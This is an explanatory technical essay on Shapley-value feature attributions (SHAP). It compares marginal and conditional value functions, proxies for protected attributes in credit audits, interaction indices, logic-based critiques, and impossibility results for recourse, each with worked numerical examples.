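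Auditors therefore need to know who chose the comparison group and why. *We need to explain our explanations* argues that researchers should stop looking for a single correct Shapley value and instead document how their choices fit the explanation's purpose and disclose those choices to the person who receives it. The 22-year-old would then have to be told that the comparison was only with other drivers under 25.

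## How should missing features be filled in when features are correlated?

With a background distribution, unlike a single baseline, we must decide whether the values filled in for the unknown features should fit the known ones. Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant 500 points, plus 100 to those who live in the north of the city. Groups A and B each make up half of the applicants, and 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north. The model doesn't use group membership, but an auditor includes it in the explanation to see whether it matters. If we know only that an applicant belongs to group A, the marginal value function still uses the overall 50% chance of living in the north and gives 550. The conditional value function uses group A's 80% chance and gives 580.

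### Two formulas

Write $x_S$ for the known features' values in the explained input, $\bar S$ for the set of unknown features, and $X$ for a random row of the data. The two value functions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

We compute the marginal expectation from a table of data by overwriting the known columns in every row with the applicant's values, running the model on all the rows and averaging the outputs. For the conditional expectation, we average the model's outputs over only the rows that already have those values. An applicant from group A who lives in the north scores 600, which splits as follows.

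| Known features | Conditional $v$ | Marginal $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 550 | 550 |
| group | 580 | 550 |
| region | 600 | 600 |
| both | 600 | 600 |
| **Share of group** | 15 | 0 |
| **Share of region** | 35 | 50 |

Both explanations sum to 50, because the two value functions agree in the first and the last row, so completeness cannot decide between them.

If half of group A lived in the north, as half of all applicants do, both versions would give 550 for a member of group A. More generally, when features are independent, the unknown features have the same distribution in the matching rows as in the whole table, so the two formulas give the same result, as Sundararajan and Najmi prove.

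Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional attributions for a linear model $\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ whose features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1).$$

The first term of each expression is the marginal attribution. The correlation moves an amount from one feature to the other, so the two correction terms cancel in the sum for any $\rho$.

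A third way of filling in values, drawing each unknown feature separately, does change the total because it also breaks the correlations among the unknown features. Sundararajan and Najmi take the model $x_1 x_2$ and data in which half the rows are $(0,0)$ and half are $(1,1)$. The average output over real rows is 0.5. If we draw each column separately, the average is 0.25, so the attributions for the input $(1,1)$ sum to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

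### Credit for features the model does not use

Critics of the conditional version usually object that it credits features the model doesn't use, as it credits group membership above. Sundararajan and Najmi give a starker example, in which the model is $y^2$ and ignores a second feature $x$. Nearly all the data consists of two equally common rows, $(x,y) = (1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, plus one very rare row, $(5,5)$. For the input $(5,5)$ the output is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Only the rare row has $x = 5$, so $x = 5$ implies $y = 5$. Whichever feature is added first therefore gets the whole difference of 22.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25. The marginal version gives the whole difference to $y$ and nothing to $x$.

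The same effect occurs in a real model, a linear regression that predicts diabetes progression in 442 patients. The model uses only 3 of the 10 available features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but the conditional version of SHAP also gave credit to the other 7.

A conditional attribution can even fall when an increase in its feature raises the model's output. In another of their examples, the model is $100x + y$ and the data has three equally common rows, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Changing the input from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ raises the output from 100 to 101, but the attribution to $y$ falls from about +16 to about −8. In this data $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, so $y = 0$ receives part of the attribution for the high value of $x$.

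The conditional shares also depend on which columns the analyst lists as features, as Kumar and colleagues show with a duplicated feature. If the quantities and prices in the firm's past quarters are independent and both average 1, both versions give 2 to the quantity and 3 to the price for the quarter with 2 units at a price of 3, as before. Adding a column with the same price in cents doesn't change the predictions, but the conditional attributions become 2.33 for the quantity and 1.33 for each price column, which still total 5. A price column now adds to the prediction only if it comes before the other one. The quantity's share rises because it is now more likely to come after a price column, when it adds 3 instead of 1.

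The marginal version gives 2, 3 and 0 if the model multiplies by the price in euros, and 2, 0 and 3 if it uses the price in cents. The price gets 3 in total either way, but which column gets the credit depends on a programmer's choice that can't be detected from the predictions. Kumar and colleagues apply their example to fairness. If only one of the two identical columns is a sensitive feature, two audits of effectively the same model can report different numbers.

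### Inputs that cannot exist

The marginal version has the opposite fault, because overwriting columns produces off-distribution inputs. In Rozenfeld's example, the explained person holds a driving licence and a background row describes a child, so the model has to score a child with a licence. Kumar and colleagues describe a data set in which $x_3 = x_1 x_2$. If we fix $x_1$ and $x_2$ and draw $x_3$ from the background, it almost never equals their product. The training data contains nothing like these inputs, so the model's outputs on them may be meaningless, but they still enter the explanation.

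Models with identical predictions on real data can therefore get very different attributions. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that if the features always satisfy an equation, adding any multiple of the difference between its two sides to a model doesn't change the model's output on real data. Suppose the firm's records also contain the invoice total $c$, which always equals $a \cdot b$. For every number $M$, the model $ab + M(c - ab)$ predicts the spending correctly. With the earlier quarter as the only background row, the marginal attributions are:

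| Model | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ | Share of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M = 0$ | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| $M = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| $M = 10$ | −18 | −27 | 50 |

Every row sums to 5. The conditional version gives all these models the same attributions, because it only averages outputs on rows that exist.

The marginal version describes the model correctly when $M = 1$, because the model copies the invoice total and a typing error in that column would change its output. Its result for $M = 10$ is harder to defend. Nobody would write such a model by hand, but training doesn't prevent a neural network from behaving erratically where it has no data.

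Frye and colleagues tested how much damage this does, using artificial data for which they knew the right explanation. Each row had 20 features, all noisy copies of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. They trained a model that detected the outliers perfectly, then checked whether the first five features got the five largest attributions. The marginal version created outliers of its own by mixing rows with different hidden values. It failed the test for a quarter of the real outliers when there was almost no noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version failed far less often.

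### What does it mean to drop a feature?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version with a causal argument. They distinguish the features of a person in the world from the numbers fed into the model. In the world, region may depend on group, or both on something else, but the model's inputs affect only its output. To find out what some inputs do, we set them to their values in the case being explained. This doesn't change the other inputs, so they keep the distribution they have in the data. Averaging the output over that distribution gives exactly the marginal value function, and we need no theory of how the features affect each other in the world.

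On this view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut of assuming independent features gave the right quantity, and the mistake was the conditional definition it was meant to approximate. Janzing and colleagues therefore object to attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional version better. In their experiments on linear models, they took a feature's coefficient times its difference from its average as the correct attribution, and the marginal version came much closer to it. But in a linear model that product is the marginal SHAP value, so this result was almost guaranteed.

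Rozenfeld adds that, for two features, the conditional attributions are the average of two causal stories, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. At most one can be true, so Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version mistakes correlation for causation. (*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead builds the value function from a causal graph that the user supplies.)

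This objection applies to reading conditional attributions as effects, but Frye and colleagues read them as information. They show that if a model predicts perfectly, its conditional value function is the probability of the outcome given the known features, so a feature gets credit for helping to predict the outcome. They checked this on survey data about drug use, with a model that uses ten yes-or-no answers to predict whether someone has taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and used the Shapley formula to divide the gains in accuracy among the answers. The results agreed with the original model's conditional attributions, averaged over the data. The statistician Kjersti Aas and others have likewise argued that explanations should account for the dependence between features.

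In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose of the explanation. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, so the explanation should be "true to the model", which calls for marginal attributions. A biologist who trains a model to find the genes behind a drug response cares about the genes rather than that particular model, and wants credit spread over all the informative ones, which calls for conditional attributions. To test this, they simulated a response determined by 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones.

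The same paper also weakens the case for the conditional version in biology. The marginal version did about as well when applied to a different regression that already spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Training that regression took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, still calls the choice "not a settled matter" and treats the conditional and marginal versions as measures of different things. In one simulation, the model is $2x_1 + x_3$, and an unused feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The model's output has a variance of 5, of which the conditional version attributes 2.72 to $x_1$, 1.28 to $x_2$ and 1 to $x_3$, while the marginal version attributes 4, 0 and 1. Choosing by purpose seems right to me, but conditional attributions always depend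 on the model as well as the data. In the lender's example, the 15 points for group membership depend both on the 100 points the model gives to the north and on where the two groups live.

### Estimating the conditional version

The conditional version is also much harder to compute. The marginal version needs only the model and some background rows, but the conditional version needs the average output given each possible set of known features. With 14 features, that means more than 16,000 averages for each person whose prediction is explained.

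Averaging the model's output over rows that exactly match the input's known features rarely works. If no other row shares any value with the explained input, the only matching row is the input itself. The first feature added then gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so averaging over all orderings gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar rows avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

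*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares two better strategies. One models the distribution of the data and draws plausible values for the unknown features. The other trains a regression to predict the model's output from the known features alone. The paper recommends assuming a standard distribution, such as the normal distribution, when it nearly fits the data, and otherwise using either a flexible generative model or a regression similar in form to the model being explained.

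Training a separate regression for every set of features is slow. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples and some new rows, and predicts the missing column directly. For each set of known features, they give it those columns and the explained model's outputs, and its prediction estimates the conditional average.

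Olsen and Christensen scored each method by the average squared distance between its estimates of $v$ and the model's predictions, which is smallest for the true conditional averages. On shellfish data with highly correlated measurements, TabPFN scored 1.14, the best earlier method 1.18, and the independence shortcut 9.14. The calculation took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, though it ran on a graphics processor instead of an ordinary one. TabPFN did worse on models whose output jumps. For a random forest that rates wines, it scored between 0.13 and 0.145, at best slightly better than the shortcut's 0.145, while regressions that were themselves random forests scored 0.07. They call TabPFN "slightly worse" on such models, which understates the gap.

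As with Kernel SHAP, the sum check can't reveal a poor estimate here. Gnasso provides confidence intervals for conditional importance over a whole data set, but they become unreliable where the two versions differ most. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.8, the 95% intervals for the two correlated features contained the true value in only 77% and 70% of runs, and more data doesn't fix this. For correlations of about 0.9 and above, Gnasso suggests reporting one number for the whole group of correlated features.

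### When the protected attribute is not in the model

Many lenders leave protected attributes such as sex or ethnicity out of their models, but other features can act as proxies for them, as region does for group membership in the lender's model. The marginal version gives an omitted attribute zero for every applicant. This is correct because the model does not use the attribute, but the groups still score differently, with group A averaging 580 points and group B 520.

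Frye and colleagues show that a marginal attribution of zero can be misleading. They trained a neural network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people. Its marginal attribution for sex was zero, but its conditional attributions were similar to the old model's.

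The conditional version can therefore reveal when a model's inputs act as proxies for a feature it doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths. Body mass index is not an input, but when they add it to the features to explain, it gets credit because it correlates with the inputs. They suggest using this to detect hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, and note that a simple correlation analysis could do the same.

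The size of a feature's conditional share is less informative than whether the share is nonzero. In the lender's example, group membership gets a share of 15 points for each member of group A and −15 for each member of group B, which accounts for 30 of the 60 points between the groups. Region gets the other 30, although the whole gap comes from where people live. If the auditor also lists a column that carries the same information as region, such as the nearest branch, each person's share for group membership shrinks from 15 points to 10. With nine such columns, counting region, it shrinks to 3. A lender that chooses the list of features could therefore make this share as small as it likes by adding such columns.

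A conditional attribution of zero does not rule out unequal outcomes between groups either. Suppose the protected attribute is the square of a feature, $z = x_1^2$, and the score is $x_1$, which is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The average score is 0 both for people with $z = 4$ and for those with $z = 1$, so the conditional and marginal versions both give $z$ zero credit. But if the lender approves scores above 1.5, it approves half of the first group and nobody in the second. If we explained the approval decision instead of the score, the conditional version would give $z$ a nonzero attribution, while the marginal version would still give it zero.

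SHAP's "tree_path_dependent" option for tree models can also mislead. It uses the number of training rows that reached each branch instead of a separate background dataset. Kumar and colleagues class it as a conditional method, but it cannot credit an attribute the model doesn't use, because the trees contain no information about it. An auditor therefore could not use it to find proxies for that attribute. Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly follow those of the marginal version.

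An auditor can check whether two groups get different scores by comparing their averages, without attributions. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) proposes estimating how much a model relies on information about a protected attribute by changing the data as little as possible until the remaining features no longer predict the attribute, then measuring how much accuracy the model loses.

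## Does a larger attribution mean that the feature mattered more?

A larger attribution means that the feature mattered more only in some models, even when the auditor has chosen a suitable baseline and value function. If a model adds up one separate contribution per feature, the marginal version of SHAP recovers those contributions exactly, each measured from its average over the background data. If features have joint effects, each attribution mixes the feature's own effect with its share of the joint ones, and the reader can't separate them. Researchers who apply formal logic to explanations also object that SHAP can give zero to the feature that determined a prediction and credit another whose value made no difference to it.

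### Equal shares of a product

Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is unknown, the value function (the model's average output given the known features) is 0, because the unknown feature's average multiplies everything else. Once all the features are known, it equals $f(x)$. Whichever order the features are revealed in, the last one therefore gets all of $f(x)$. Each feature comes last in $1/d$ of the orders, so every Shapley value is $f(x)/d$, even if the features have very different values.

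For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(10, 0.1)$ with a zero baseline, the output is 1 and each feature gets an attribution of 0.5. Suppose both features usually have a magnitude of about 1. Then the first feature's value makes the product about ten times larger than usual and the second's makes it about ten times smaller, yet their attributions are equal and positive. The model $x_1/20 + 5x_2$ has the same output and attributions at this input, although there each feature contributes its 0.5 regardless of the other's value.

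Kumar and colleagues compare this with a rule that gives equal shares to all features except the dummies. That rule is useless for a linear model, because a feature with a huge coefficient gets the same credit as one with a tiny coefficient. They write that Shapley values are just as uninformative for non-additive models if you want to know which change in the data would move the prediction most. This is true of the product with zero averages, but not of every non-additive model. In the spending example with baseline $(1,1)$, the attributions of 2 and 3 partly reflect the features' own effects of 1 and 2. The equal split for the product is also defensible, as it was for $x_1^{100} x_2$, because the factors are equally necessary.

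### What one number per feature hides

The Shapley value divides each group's piece of the value function equally among the group's members, and the product is an extreme case of this. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) concludes that nobody can tell from the attributions alone whether a model adds separate effects or combines features in complicated ways. It also concludes that a feature can get zero even though it takes part in several joint effects, because effects with opposite signs can cancel.

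For example, suppose rain raises a shop's daily profit by 1 if the shop stocks umbrellas and lowers it by 1 if it stocks ice cream, and nothing else affects profit. The model is $x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$, where $x_1$ is rain, $x_2$ is umbrellas and $x_3$ is ice cream. We compare a rainy day in a shop that stocks both with a dry day in a shop that stocks neither. Umbrellas get an attribution of +1/2, ice cream gets −1/2, and rain gets 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. A reader who ranks the features by attribution would conclude that rain played no part.

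### Numbers for pairs and larger groups

An interaction index assigns numbers to groups of features as well as to single features. Bordt and von Luxburg define $n$-Shapley values, which cover every group of up to $n$ features. They also satisfy completeness, so the values for all these groups sum to the prediction minus the base value.

With $n = 2$, a pair's number is its joint effect, meaning what the two features jointly add beyond what each adds alone, averaged over the possible sets of other known features. We subtract half of that number from each member's Shapley value, so that the total stays the same. In the spending example, the pair gets 2, the quantity gets 2 − 1 = 1 and the price gets 3 − 1 = 2. These are the three pieces from which we derived the Shapley value, and they still sum to 5. With $n = d$, the numbers are always exactly the pieces, but 20 features then require more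 than a million numbers, compared with 210 for singles and pairs.

If an explanation includes only individual features and pairs, any larger joint effects in the model have to be assigned to those terms, and different interaction indices divide them differently. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with baseline $(0,0,0)$ and input $(1,1,1)$, the entire change in output comes from the three-way interaction.

| Explanation | Each feature | Each pair | The triple | Sum |
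|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | – | – | 1 |
| $n$-Shapley values, $n = 2$ | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| Shapley Taylor index up to pairs | 0 | 1/3 | – | 1 |
| $n$-Shapley values, $n = 3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No feature in this model can lower the output when it rises from 0 to 1, so the −1/6 is there only to make the total balance. Completeness therefore doesn't single out one interaction index, just as it doesn't single out one attribution method. The disagreement disappears once the explanation covers groups of features as large as the largest interaction in the model. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, with the marginal value function, $n$-Shapley values, the Shapley Taylor index and the Faith-Shap index are then identical and describe the model exactly.

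The joint effects of larger groups of features are also harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, whose output depends only on a joint effect of $k$ features. With too few background samples, the estimates contained effects of smaller groups that the function does not have. For $k = 3$, these false effects disappeared with enough samples. For $k = 7$, the method reliably detected the large interaction, but a precise estimate would have needed impractically many samples.

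### When one number is enough

The case $n = 1$ covers generalized additive models, which add up one curve of any shape per feature. Marginal SHAP gives each feature the height of its curve minus the curve's average over the background, as with a scorecard's points. This holds however strongly the features depend on each other. For conditional SHAP, it holds only if the features are independent.

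Here a larger attribution does mean a larger contribution, relative to the background. Two people with the same income get the same attribution for income, whatever their other features are. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this by training an additive model on a data set about travel to work and running the ordinary Kernel SHAP software on the model. The attributions of the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on that feature's curve.

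An auditor can check for interactions by plotting one feature's marginal attributions for many people against the feature's value. An additive model produces a single curve. If people with the same value get different attributions, the feature interacts with others (or the estimates are noisy). In Bordt and von Luxburg's plots for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training rows, the attributions for age scattered widely around a trend. The scatter shrank as they let the explanation assign effects to larger groups of features.

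A model can leave out interactions without losing much accuracy. Across four data sets, Bordt and von Luxburg found that additive models did fairly well against boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, although on the more complex data sets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifier relied on very large interactions but still tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

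### The feature that settles the prediction

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's output whatever values the other features take, meaning that no smaller part of the set does so. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) writes such reasons as rules, for instance "if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, then the output is 0". A prediction can have several sufficient reasons, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of them and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature also belongs to no minimal set of features whose values could be changed to alter the output.

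Suppose a bank stops a payment for checking if the payment is large ($x_1 = 1$) or the account is new ($x_2 = 1$), so the output is $x_1$ OR $x_2$. All four combinations are equally common. The bank stops a large payment from an old account, which is the input $(1,0)$. The size is enough by itself to stop the payment, so $x_1 = 1$ is the only sufficient reason and the age of the account is irrelevant.

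| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 |
| $x_2 = 0$ | 1/2 |
| both | 1 |

SHAP gives $x_1$ the average of 1 − 3/4 and 1 − 1/2, which is 3/8. It gives $x_2$ the average of 1/2 − 3/4 and 1 − 1, which is −1/8. The two sum to 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, as completeness requires, but $x_2$ has a nonzero attribution even though it is irrelevant.

In this example the relevant feature at least ranks first. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026), a conference lecture, gives a family of models where it doesn't. One of them could describe electricity bills. Customers on a fixed tariff pay 100 euros a month, while customers on a flexible tariff pay 40 in a windy month and 120 in a calm one. If all four combinations of tariff and weather are equally common, the average bill is 90. For a fixed-tariff customer in a calm month, the tariff alone guarantees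 the bill of 100.

SHAP nevertheless gives the tariff 0 and the weather +10. Adding the tariff first raises the expected bill from 90 to 100. Adding it after the weather lowers the expected bill from 110 to 100, because half of the customers in a calm month pay 120. These two changes cancel. With other prices, the weather's attribution can be arbitrarily large while the tariff's stays at 0.

Marques-Silva also reports counts for all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features, each at all 16 possible inputs.

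| Problem | Functions with the problem at some input | Cases per 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero attribution | 99.7% | 74.5 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0 |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.9% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest attribution of all | 1.9% | 0.2 |

The first column overstates how common the problem is, because a function counts if it goes wrong at even one of its 16 inputs. Rankings are wrong in this sense at about one input in ten. These are also arbitrary functions with uniform inputs, not trained models with real data, so the counts are weak evidence of how often a bank or an insurer would meet the problem. They do show that the problem doesn't require an unusual function. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that such functions exist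 for any number of features above two or three. According to Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, the same failures occur in models with continuous inputs and outputs, including smooth ones.

### What the negative number is right about

The account's age did lower the expected output. Learning that the account is old lowers the chance of a stop from 3/4 to 1/2 if nothing else is known, and leaves it unchanged if the payment is already known to be large. The attribution of −1/8 is the average of those two changes, −1/4 and 0. SHAP explains why the output is 1 rather than the average of 3/4, and −1/8 is correct for that question. A sufficient reason identifies the facts that settled the outcome, which is probably what a customer who phones the bank wants to know.

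For the electricity bill, choosing a comparison that suits the customer removes the conflict. If we compare the customer with a flexible-tariff customer in the same calm month, the tariff gets −20 and the weather gets 0. But a customer who sees only the comparison with the average, where the tariff gets 0, is likely to conclude wrongly that the tariff made no difference.

Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading if it gives an irrelevant feature a nonzero value or a relevant feature zero. By that definition, SHAP is provably misleading. Whether it misleads a person depends on what the person thinks the numbers mean, and the critics have a good point about how advocates have described the method. Marques-Silva quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. The dummy axiom guarantees this only for features that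 never change the value function, and the account's age does change it when the payment's size is unknown. A reader of their description would expect the age to get zero for this payment.

Létoffé and colleagues want scientists to reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. That seems right for conclusions about which feature determined the outcome of a particular case, but less convincing for uses that only need the attributions to add up to the right total, such as splitting the gap between two groups' average scores among features.

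### Repairing the value function

Marques-Silva does not blame Shapley's theory for these results, only the value function. The proposed repair keeps the Shapley formula and replaces the average output with a test of whether the known features guarantee the output:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

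For the stopped payment, the value is 1 whenever $x_1$ is known and 0 otherwise, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. For the electricity bill, the tariff gets 1 and the weather gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues report a proof that a feature gets zero under this value function exactly when it is irrelevant. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva point out in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that other logic-based scores, such as counts of how often a feature appears in sufficient reasons, are not Shapley values.

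After this repair, auditors can use the scores to see which features determined a premium of 620 euros, but not how the 120 euros above the average divide among them. The contributions still add up to the difference between the value with all features known and the value with none known, but the first is always 1 and the second is always 0 (unless the model is constant). The scores therefore sum to 1 for every prediction, and none of them is negative.

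Numerical outputs also need a tolerance, because a change of one cent should hardly count as a different bill. Létoffé and colleagues let the user choose it. With a tolerance of 0 euros, the tariff gets all the attribution. With a tolerance of 20 euros, a bill of 120 counts as the same as 100, so a calm month also guarantees the output, and the tariff and the weather get 1/2 each.

The same researchers had first tried a milder change, which Marques-Silva calls an initial compromise. It replaces the average output with the probability that the output stays the same. This fixes the electricity example by giving the tariff 1/2 and the weather 0. It doesn't help with the stopped payment, because there the probability that the output stays the same equals the average output, so $x_2$ still gets −1/8.

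Checking a guarantee over all possible inputs is feasible for decision trees and some other simple models, but not in general for complex ones. nuSHAP, the software that implements the repair, therefore checks only a sample. It counts a set of features as sufficient if every row in the sample that matches the explained input on those features has the same output. It then averages over enough random feature orders to keep each score within 0.0015 of its exact value with at least 98.5% probability. That margin doesn't include any error from checking a sample instead of all possible inputs.

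The result depends heavily on the sample. If the sample is the training data and no other row shares any value with the explained input, every feature passes the test and all get equal shares, as in the conditional version of SHAP with exact matches. This problem doesn't arise with the inputs that the SHAP software creates, because they combine the explained input's values with values from background rows. But using them brings back the off-distribution inputs of the marginal version.

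Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 data sets, giving both the same sampled inputs. They scored the agreement between the two programs' top five features from 0 to 1, with more weight on the first few places. The average agreement was 0.84 on a small data set about iris flowers and 0.70 on another small one, but 0.05 on an insurance data set and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the rankings, which overstates the result for the smallest data sets. We would expect low agreement between two methods with different value functions, and it can't show which one serves a user better, though Marques-Silva takes it as evidence that the SHAP software produces poor results. Marques-Silva still described nuSHAP as a prototype in July 2026.

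Some of the same researchers now consider the all-or-nothing test too coarse. Under that test, a set of features that leaves a 99% chance of the same output is worth as little as one that leaves a 1% chance. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) proposes a finer score called AxFi. It considers inputs that have a different output from the explained input and differ from it in a minimal set of features. It then values a set of known features by how many of these inputs the set rules out.

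In their example, a model has three features, and fixing any two of them guarantees the output. The all-or-nothing test therefore gives each feature 1/3. Seven minimal changes alter the output. One involves features 1 and 2, four involve features 1 and 3, and two involve features 2 and 3. Fixing a feature rules out every change that involves it, and the Shapley formula splits each change equally between its two features. Feature 1 gets 2.5 of the 7 (36%), feature 2 gets 1.5 (21%) and feature 3 gets 3 (43%).

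These percentages depend partly on how many values each feature can take. Features 1 and 3 have three possible values and feature 2 has two, so there are more ways to change the output through features 1 and 3. If the analyst merged two of feature 3's values into one category, the counts could change even though the explained input stayed the same. The analyst must therefore decide which alternatives to include, much as a SHAP user must choose a background distribution.

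## Do attributions show how the prediction would change?

A customer who learns which features raised an insurance premium will probably want to know how to lower it. Attributions don't necessarily show this, because increasing a feature with a positive attribution can lower the output. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature. Their model is $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, which peaks at $x = 1$, and the background values of $x$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of $(x-1)^2$ over this background is 2, so the average output is 0. At $x = 1$ the output is 2, so by completeness the feature's attribution is +2, but moving $x$ in either direction lowers the output.

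The inputs $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1.5$ both have an output of 1.75, and so an attribution of +1.75. Raising $x$ a little increases the output at 0.5 and decreases it at 1.5, so the attribution alone doesn't show which way the output would change.

The sign of an attribution can also flip when only the background data changes. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model $x_1 - x_2^2$ and the input $(16, 4)$, where the attribution of $x_2$ is the background average of $x_2^2$ minus 16. If the background values of $x_2$ are uniformly distributed between 2 and 5, that average is 13 and the attribution is −3. If they are uniformly distributed between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. The slope in $x_2$ at this input is −8 in both cases, so raising $x_2$ lowers the score.

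### Two tests for an attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about failures of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They were responding to a common way of reading attributions, and they quote an example from Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who analysed eligibility rules for cancer trials in 2021 and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule "had no effect" on their measure of survival.

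Their user sees the attributions for one input and wants to know how the model behaves nearby, when one feature moves by at most a distance $\delta$ and the others stay fixed. They formalise two tasks:

- **Recourse**, meaning a change that gets a person a better outcome. The user has to decide whether the output is higher on average when the feature rises by up to $\delta$ than when it falls by up to $\delta$.
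- **Spurious features**, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, which the model should ignore. The user has to decide whether the output stays the same when the feature moves, or changes by at least some amount $\varepsilon$.

In each task, the user applies a decision rule that uses the attributions to choose one of the two answers, possibly with some randomness. Specificity is the probability that the rule gives the first answer when that answer is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it gives the second answer when that one is true. Bilodeau and colleagues evaluate each probability on the model where it is lowest.

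Someone who ignores the attributions and gives the second answer 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Guessing at any other rate also gives a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1, so a rule beats guessing only if its sum is greater than 1.

### Changing the model far from the input

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(x)$ minus the average output over the background. That average depends on the model's outputs far from $x$, which can change without affecting the outputs near $x$.

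Suppose a lender's score depends only on income. An applicant earns 30,000 euros and has a score of 600. The baseline is an income of 50,000 euros. Four possible models differ in how the score changes between 25,000 and 35,000 euros and in the score at the baseline, with straight lines in between.

| Score between 25,000 and 35,000 | Score at 50,000 | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|
| rises from 590 to 610 | 550 | +50 |
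| rises from 590 to 610 | 650 | −50 |
| falls from 610 to 590 | 550 | +50 |
| falls from 610 to 590 | 650 | −50 |

An income attribution of +50 is possible whether a raise would help the applicant or hurt them. It is also possible if the model's output is flat around an income of 30,000, so the attribution doesn't show whether a small change in income would affect the prediction.

With a background distribution, the proof draws a straight line outward from one edge of the interval around $x$ and tilts it. If some of the background lies under the line, tilting it changes the average output, so choosing the slope can produce any attribution. An extreme attribution may require a model with extreme scores. If only 1% of the background rows lie under the line, shifting the attribution by 50 points requires shifting those rows' scores by 5,000 points on average. But a rule fails if a rising model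 and a falling one share an attribution, as they do in the table, and that attribution need not be extreme.

Linearity extends the argument to many features. Bilodeau and colleagues need it only for models that add up one curve per feature, where each feature must get the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model. So if only income has an effect in a model with 20 features, its attribution is the same as in a model with income alone. The counterexamples are therefore additive models, for which marginal SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. But that contribution is the height of the feature's curve above its average, which is different from the curve's slope.

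The theorem follows directly. For any rule, there is a model that fits the first answer and a model that fits the second, both with the same attributions, so the rule treats them alike. Hence, for every complete and linear method and every rule that uses only the attributions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

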